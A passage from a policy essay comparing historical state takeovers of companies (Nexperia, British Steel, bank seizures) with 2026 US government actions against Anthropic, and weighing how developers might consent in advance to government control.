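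Karremans issued his order to protect Europe's supply of chips, but it led to a shortage. He might still have been right that the factories and know-how would otherwise have left Europe, but nobody can now check. China began to allow some exports again in November, after a trade truce with the United States, and on 19 November he suspended the order, which had been in force for 50 days.

The court's measures continued, because they didn't depend on the minister's order. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of how Zhang had run the company. The dispute has since spread to several courts:

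- A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, ITEC, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026).
- Wingtech is demanding 8 billion yuan in damages from Nexperia and others, as reported in China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).
- Nexperia is suing Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026).
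- In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), published by a Chinese state-run newspaper.

The officials appointed by the court are looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They deny that they plan to divide the company, but Wingtech claims that they proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest. By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's own shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Other problems may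 have contributed, but the fall fits the earlier point that owners can lose a fortune even if the state takes only control and leaves them their shares.

A frontier developer could have similar weak points abroad. It might rent data centers in several countries, and a foreign government could order the local operators to ignore instructions from the new managers. If those data centers held copies of the model's weights, a takeover at home would not secure those copies.

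### British Steel, from April 2025

British Steel falls between a failing bank and a successful developer. The Chinese company Jingye bought it out of insolvency in March 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). By 2025 British Steel's two blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, in northern England, were losing £700,000 a day by Jingye's account. They were the last in Britain that could make steel from raw materials. Jingye wanted to close them. The government offered money to keep them running, but they couldn't agree on terms, and Jingye stopped buying enough raw materials.

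A blast furnace that runs out of coal and ore cools, and restarting it is difficult and very expensive. The government therefore faced a visible deadline, much as it does when a bank can't open on Monday. It recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April 2025, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The act let ministers give orders to the company, enter its sites by force if necessary and prosecute managers who disobeyed. That morning, before the bill passed, steelworkers had stopped Jingye executives from entering key parts of the plant. The workers sided with the state because they stood to lose their jobs if the furnaces closed.

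Officials got the raw materials delivered, and the furnaces kept running. Jingye remained the legal owner for another fifteen months. On 16 July 2026, the government nationalized the company, protecting 2,700 jobs in Scunthorpe (Ingham, 2026, *British Steel nationalised as ministers refuse to let it go bust*).

Jingye is now seeking compensation. The government promised an independent valuation to decide whether it owes Jingye anything, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026). Jingye has started formal talks under an investment treaty between Britain and China, and may go on to international arbitration. It complains that Britain is offering "virtually zero", and says it rescued the steelmaker in 2020, made it profitable within a year and kept investing afterwards (Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over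 British Steel nationalization* (2026)). In late August it was still demanding payment for all its losses, according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026).

A low valuation is easier to defend here than for an AI developer, because few buyers would pay much for a plant that loses over £250 million a year. The valuer will still have to decide what the business would have been worth without the takeover, which the two sides also disputed over Northern Rock. Britain also ended up owning the company, which bank resolution is supposed to avoid.

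Parliament's one-day law would be hard to copy for a frontier AI developer. Members of Parliament could all understand that the furnaces were about to go cold, but it would have been much harder for them to decide in a day whether an AI model had become too dangerous.

### The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

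On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's business partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts these details. In it, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

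In an analysis excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished two demands the Pentagon might have made under the act. It could have insisted on the existing model without the contractual limits, or ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards. Rozenshtein considered the first demand legally contested and the second more extreme. He thought Congress should set the rules for military AI, because the act's main powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories.

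Hegseth never used the act. Anthropic publicly refused his terms on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked Claude that day. The Pentagon's formal justification, a four-page memo, is dated 2 March, three days after the announcements.

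The government had a serious argument. Officials said that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights. They also worried that Anthropic might secretly change Claude to stop it from doing things the company disapproved of, and a military has good reason not to rely on a supplier it distrusts. The memo cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

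But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by ending the contract, as Huddleston and DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argue in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026). Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also gave the court evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Officials then dropped most of their original risk assessment and relied on their lack of trust in the company.

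Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. The results so far conflict.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, which violated its right to free speech, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the statute, which covers sabotage by an adversary and requires the secretary to find that milder measures aren't available. The government's records didn't show which milder measures he had considered.

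The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the label under the second statute. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

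CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves government contractors unsure what might count as a risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

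The government's announcements immediately led more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with worries about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. But the threats did not make Anthropic change its terms, and officials who had called it a danger kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, Anthropic was briefing agencies on its new Mythos model and discussing how they could use it. An authority that takes over a developer may also end up accusing the company in court while depending on its help.

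### The order of 12 June

The second clash was closer to the halt that some advocates want. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most advanced models. Fable 5 was open to the public, and Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic concluded that it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone, and announced that day that it was doing so (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)).

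Lutnick had threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties, and he didn't need soldiers or new managers. Anthropic could carry out the order with a few people, and it complied while publicly disagreeing. The order restricted who could use the models, but officials seized nothing, and the weights stayed with Anthropic.

Lutnick probably based the order on a 2018 law on exports of technology with military uses, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department often sends chipmakers private letters telling them that they need a license for a particular customer. These letters take effect without the usual public consultation, but the department had never used one so broadly. Lawfare called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, quoted in Reason's *The White House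 vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), found the order's legal basis at least plausible, unlike the supply chain label's. But the Harvard Law Review noted that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

No court ruled on the dispute because it ended too soon. Tech Policy Press reported that in late June Lutnick let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide the next day. A developer that expects a quick settlement has little reason to sue, so a government could use such an order repeatedly without a judge reviewing it.

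The official reasons were unclear. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models and didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic understood the real concern to be the way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Lutnick later said that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests (Bove 2026, in Fortune).

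The case for the order is that a model good at finding software flaws could quickly help attackers if its safeguards failed. Officials may also have had classified evidence. Turning the model off for a few weeks while they checked was a fairly mild precaution compared with a takeover.

Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. More than a hundred security experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The digital rights group EFF objected that the government left models with similar hacking abilities uncontrolled, and that defenders lost a good tool for repairing their software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in playing down the risk, but the experts' support makes its technical claim more credible.

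Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger.

### Seizing a company for the wrong reasons

A power to take over dangerous companies can also be used against companies that have annoyed the government. Anthropic had been in a public feud with the administration for months before the June order, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that the order was another attempt to hurt the company.

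The evidence of an improper motive is much stronger for February than for June. In February, Trump called Anthropic "radical left", Hegseth accused it of arrogance, and the government gave its formal reasons after the punishment. A judge who examined the records found retaliation. In June, another company gave a plausible warning, the legal basis was better, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. Outsiders can't rule out a grudge, partly because the government never published its evidence. But the accusation alone proves little, because any developer under such an order would have reason to blame politics.

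The older seizures also mixed their stated purpose with others. Roosevelt used a law meant to protect war production to enforce a union contract at a retailer. Truman seized the mills instead of using an available labor law that unions hated. In the Nexperia case, court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American trade restrictions. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

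The trial judge in the Biscayne case found that bank regulators had misbehaved, but Biscayne was in fact insolvent, and Silicon Valley Bank had in fact run out of cash. A finding that an AI developer is dangerous would depend on disputed tests and perhaps on secret intelligence, so a false accusation would be much harder to detect than one against a bank.

Even a fairly trustworthy government could carry out many abusive takeovers if real emergencies are rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a developer becomes dangerous enough to justify a takeover, and that officials then act 80% of the time. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that officials have a grudge against a safe developer, and that they then invent a danger and seize the firm 30% of the time. Each year there would be a 1.6% chance of a justified takeover and a 1.5% chance of an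 abusive one, so nearly half of all takeovers would be abuses. If an independent reviewer blocked 80% of the abusive takeovers and mistakenly blocked 10% of the justified ones, about 83% of those that went ahead would be justified.

The harm from misuse also depends on what officials can do with the company once they control it. If they can only halt its work, they can punish its owners and help its rivals. If they hold the model weights, they could give those to an intelligence agency. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. If they run the company, they also control a product that hundreds of millions of people use to find information. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that a government with a large stake in an AI company could limit what the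 company's models tell people about the government and gain access to users' private data.

These risks would exist even without a takeover power, because officials can already pressure a developer in other ways. The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will keep expanding its control through improvised responses to crises, while the companies stay privately owned. A statute could at least require officials to give reasons before they act and let an independent body examine the evidence. But the supply chain law already required written findings, and Hegseth announced his decision before they were written.

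The table sets the four seizures beside the two AI disputes.

| Case | Condition of the firm | Legal basis | Resistance | Length of control | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | Profitable | 1943 law on wartime labor disputes | Chairman refused to leave or cooperate; company fought in court | Two weeks in Chicago, then almost ten months in seven cities | Returned to its owners; declined later for other reasons |
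| Steel mills, 1952 | Working and solvent | None, as the Supreme Court ruled | Companies sued the same night but kept the mills running | 55 days | Returned to their owners, then a 53-day strike |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Profitable | 1952 law on essential goods, plus a court order | Wingtech sued; China blocked exports | 50 days for the minister's order; the court's measures continue after fourteen months | Split in practice between Europe and China; officials seeking investors |
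| British Steel, 2025 | Losing about £700,000 a day | Emergency law passed in one day | Jingye demands compensation under a treaty | Fifteen months of control, then nationalization | Furnaces still running under state ownership |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Growing fast | Two supply chain laws; Defense Production Act only threatened | Refused the terms and sued in two courts | No takeover; one label struck down, the other still in force | Lost government work but kept growing |
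| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Growing fast | Export controls | Obeyed the same day but objected in public | No takeover; models restricted for up to 19 days | Both models restored; large share sale in November |

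## Whether developers could agree in advance

Unlike the owners of Montgomery Ward and Nexperia, bank owners have arguably agreed that the state can take control of their companies. A bank needs a charter to operate, and the state also offers it deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. The state's takeover powers come with those benefits. If a developer accepted a similar bargain while it was on good terms with the government, its owners would have a weaker complaint about a later takeover.

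### What bank owners agree to

The benefits are worth a lot of money. Depositors who trust the insurance don't need to study the bank's accounts, and they accept lower interest. If insurance lowers the rate a bank pays on $100 billion of deposits by one percentage point, the bank saves $1 billion a year, before premiums. Central-bank loans can also keep a bank open through a cash shortage that would close another kind of firm.

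Investors can refuse the bargain by funding lenders that don't take deposits, such as mortgage companies and private credit funds. These lenders pay more to borrow, but the FDIC's ordinary receivership power doesn't cover them. An operating bank has much less choice because it could hardly survive without deposit insurance, but most of its shareholders knew that when they invested.

American courts have enforced this bargain. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a California thrift without a prior hearing. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a thrift created under a federal law couldn't keep the law's benefits while attacking one of its important conditions. In 1992 a federal appeals court denied compensation to the owner of another California thrift, Saratoga Savings. The judges held that a firm in such a closely regulated business had no right to keep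 officials out when the law allowed a conservatorship or receivership.

Someone can agree to a rule and still deny that officials applied it correctly. Franklin and Biscayne had both accepted federal insurance, but they still sued. US law also lists the consent of a bank's board as a separate ground for takeover, which would be pointless if every bank had already consented by accepting its charter. The holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had agreed in advance that the bonds would be written down to zero in a crisis, and they still went to court over whether such a crisis had occurred.

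Advance consent is therefore most useful when the trigger is easy to check. A bank's owners accept that they may lose the bank if it becomes insolvent, but a developer that agreed to a takeover "if its models become too dangerous" would be accepting whatever future officials thought that meant. The rules can also change after people invest. Congress widened the regulator's powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July 2008, less than six weeks before the takeover, and shareholders who disliked the change could only sell.

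### What a state could offer

A developer in the United States doesn't need a federal license to train or release a model. Congress could require one, but the government would then be offering developers permission to do what they could already do.

Government contracts are a weak inducement for a developer to agree to a possible takeover. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, little more than one day's revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, suggests making good security a condition of federal grants and contracts. A developer might well accept that condition, since it wants to protect its weights anyway, but it would be much less likely to risk losing the company for so little revenue.

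The state could also limit what a developer has to pay if its models cause a disaster, as the United States has done for nuclear power plants since 1957. Suppose a company worth $900 billion has a 1% chance of causing damage larger than its whole value. A liability cap of $100 billion would save its owners $800 billion in that case, so it is worth $8 billion to them. If accepting the cap also brought a 2% chance of seizure without compensation, it would cost them $18 billion, and they should refuse. The cap would also give them less reason to be careful. Both leading developers have argued against broad protection from liability. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes "blanket safe harbors", and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues that obeying federal rules should not in itself give a company immunity.

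Energy and sites for data centers look more promising. A developer with large commitments to buy computing power could lose a lot of money waiting for a permit or a grid connection. The federal government owns land and can speed up some approvals, though states and utilities control much of the rest. But the government can't easily take this benefit back once the data center is running, whereas a bank needs its deposit insurance every day.

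Protection against foreign spies would be a continuing benefit for developers that agreed. Winter and Bullock point out that the US government has decades of experience in guarding secrets, and has intelligence about foreign governments' aims that no company can buy. But the government also wants to keep model weights away from foreign spies, so it would probably help even a developer that had refused the bargain. It therefore couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw its protection.

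A developer short of money would be the easiest to persuade. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter alone was most of that. If private investors lost patience, OpenAI might give up a good deal of independence for public money. Anthropic has large cash reserves and could easily refuse. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to attract the developers that need help and miss the most successful ones.

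### Conditions attached to a permit

If the government couldn't buy developers' consent to a takeover, it might require it. Congress could forbid the release of powerful models without a license and grant licenses only to companies that accepted a takeover power. How far Congress could go in imposing that condition depends largely on two Supreme Court cases that also came up in connection with compensation.

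In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the government had to pay for using data that it had promised to keep secret. But Congress changed the pesticide law in 1978, and after that applicants knew how officials might use or disclose their data. The Court held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after the change, because it had knowingly given up the data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, and the law's conditions served a legitimate public purpose.

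The government made a similar argument in *Horne*, telling raisin growers that nobody had forced them into the raisin business and that they could have sold their grapes for wine. The Court rejected it because selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may "hold hostage" until the owner gives up a constitutional right. Chief Justice John Roberts called raisins "a healthy snack" to distinguish them from the pesticides in *Monsanto*.

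A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is much more like a pesticide than a raisin. But Monsanto gave up only information about its products, not the company. Courts would probably let a license require safety tests, inspections, secure storage of weights and obedience to a halt order, but they would be much less likely to let it require the owners to surrender the whole business without payment. In cases about building permits, the Supreme Court requires a condition to address the harm the permit might cause and to be roughly proportionate to it. Courts have not settled how far that test applies outside land use, but a power to lock down dangerous weights would pass it more easily than a demand for half the company's stock.

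A freely negotiated contract could go further than a license. In *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), a warehouse company that had fallen behind on its payments got easier terms by agreeing that its creditor could get a court judgment against it without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement because the company had lawyers, knew what it was signing and received something in return. So a developer could probably waive its right to a hearing before a takeover. The justices warned, however, that they might decide differently if one side had much more bargaining power, and a government that controls permission to operate has a lot of that power.

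### What the arrangements of 2026 allow

Several agreements and proposals from 2026 show how much developers were prepared to accept. Their relevance to a takeover depends on what the state could do if a developer later withdrew its consent.

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A developer can refuse without breaking the order, which states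 that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

That disclaimer covers only the access scheme, so officials keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)). The details of the access scheme were also confidential. In September, critics wrote to Trump urging him to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation). A developer's investors therefore couldn't read the terms, whereas anyone can read the legal grounds for seizing a bank before buying its shares.

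The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, also relies on goodwill. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord imposes no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that laws might follow (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards in place a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that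 the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposes requiring a test of the most capable models before public release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the test and recommend safeguards, but it couldn't block the release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the center's staff and equipment allowed.

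Anthropic would let the state do more. Its framework sets out options under which an agency could fine a developer, block further releases until the developer fixed a problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency might have to go to court first. It might also be allowed to act only on listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Under that limit, officials could not act on their own prediction of danger, unlike the regulator that seized Franklin Savings. None of these remedies would stop a developer from training a new model.

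Other developers' leaders prefer less direct state control. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants a federal agency that would have the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries, with access to models and markets as the reward for complying.

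The strongest proposed power to halt a developer comes from outside the industry, in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Named senior officials could immediately stop a developer from training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and could recall one already in service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force for a fixed period while the court considered the case. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If the court failed to rule in time, the developer would win, whereas under Title II of Dodd-Frank the government wins if the judge misses the deadline.

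ARI's proposal for oversight before an emergency also borrows from banking. Permanent teams, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks, would examine developers. Each developer would have to state in advance the conditions under which it would stop development or release. That would make a later halt easier to defend, since officials could point to the developer's own standard. But a developer that feared a halt would have reason to set the standard as loosely as the regulator allowed.

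In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary talks about a different kind of arrangement, in which OpenAI would give the government 5% of the company. The proposed range was 1% to 5%, and OpenAI would donate the shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*. The shares would go into a public wealth fund that could share the gains from AI with citizens. A 5% stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation that The Next Web (2026) used, and would be worth $62.5 billion at the later valuation of $1.25 trillion. But 5% of the votes wouldn't let officials replace the managers or stop a training run, and the stake would create the same conflict of interest as any other public stake.

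| Arrangement | Status | What the state could do if the developer objected |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, voluntary | Nothing under the access scheme itself |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Require a test before release, but not block the release |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal with several options | Impose fines, block new releases and restrict existing models |
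| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | Halt training, internal use or release at once, subject to court review |
| 5% stake in OpenAI | Preliminary talks in July | Vote a small minority of the shares, if they carried votes |

None of these proposals would give the state control of the firm. Officials couldn't dismiss the managers, take possession of the weights or run the business, even under ARI's emergency orders. The proposals do suggest that at least one leading developer would accept a legal power to block its products, which would help a government that wanted only to keep a dangerous model off the market.

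A government that wanted control by agreement could ask for a "golden share", a special share that carries a veto but little or no financial value. In 2025 Nippon Steel gave the US government one to win approval for its purchase of U.S. Steel. The share lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters. An AI developer could issue a share that carried no powers until a court confirmed a defined emergency, and then let officials appoint the board. Nippon agreed because it badly wanted a deal that the government could block. A thriving developer might be in the same position if it needed approval to buy a rival or accept a large foreign investment.

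### Powers that outlast their authors

Winter and Bullock argue for preparing early even though nobody knows which rules will be needed. They argue that AI might transform society within ten years, and that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. Hiring experts and building a competent agency takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may regulate clumsily and more harshly than it needs to.

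They would spend almost without limit on preparation but avoid heavy regulation for now. The government would collect confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and help secure the weights. Suppose this costs $10 billion and has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of a $50 trillion disaster by one percentage point, but otherwise achieves nothing. The expected benefit is $25 billion, so the program is worth its cost even though it will probably fail.

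Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They think officials appeared to be abusing their powers, yet in a real emergency a government might need to use the same powers quickly to cut a company out of the military supply chain or force it to change a model. A takeover law would pose the same problem on a larger scale, and the people who wrote it couldn't choose who used it later. ARI would let its whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That is a useful check, but any nine-year period includes at least two presidential elections, so a different president could hold the powers before they expired.

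Winter and Bullock propose building abilities that protect citizens without making it easier to threaten them. Testing models fits that description well, but a living will doesn't, because it would also show a hostile government how to seize the weights. A legislature could have an independent body hold the plan and require a judge's order to open it. Winter and Bullock also suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. This would limit what a government could do with a seized model if officials obeyed the ban and didn't retrain the model.

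### When the promise becomes expensive

A developer might agree to a takeover power while it is small and still want to escape it later. Suppose a start-up has a 1% chance of becoming worth $900 billion and will otherwise be worth very little. The government offers it $1 billion worth of computing power in exchange for a 5% chance of seizing it without compensation if it succeeds. The expected cost to the owners is 1% of 5% of $900 billion, or $450 million, so they accept.

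If the company succeeds, the same clause costs its owners $45 billion, a hundred times as much, and they have already used the computing power. They may have signed in good faith, but they now have strong reason to lobby for repeal, move work abroad or argue in court that the clause is invalid. A seizure would also cost them as much as if they had never agreed to it.

OpenAI dropped an early limit on investors' profits once it stood in the way of raising very large sums. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and received a stake of about 26%, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions before they let the change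 go ahead, so the company didn't simply break its word.

A purely voluntary promise is weaker still because, as ARI observes, developers can revise their own safety commitments whenever they like. Winter and Bullock call it "a recipe for disaster" to trust such promises when billions of dollars are at stake. A takeover clause would last longer if it were written into the company's charter and the government could veto any amendment. People who bought shares afterwards could hardly call the clause unfair, since they would have paid less because of it, but the founders and early employees would still want it removed.

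The government might not keep its side of the agreement either. The Pentagon, for example, accepted restrictions from Anthropic and later demanded an end to them. A developer that accepted a takeover clause in return for compensation and a fair hearing would have to trust future officials to provide both.
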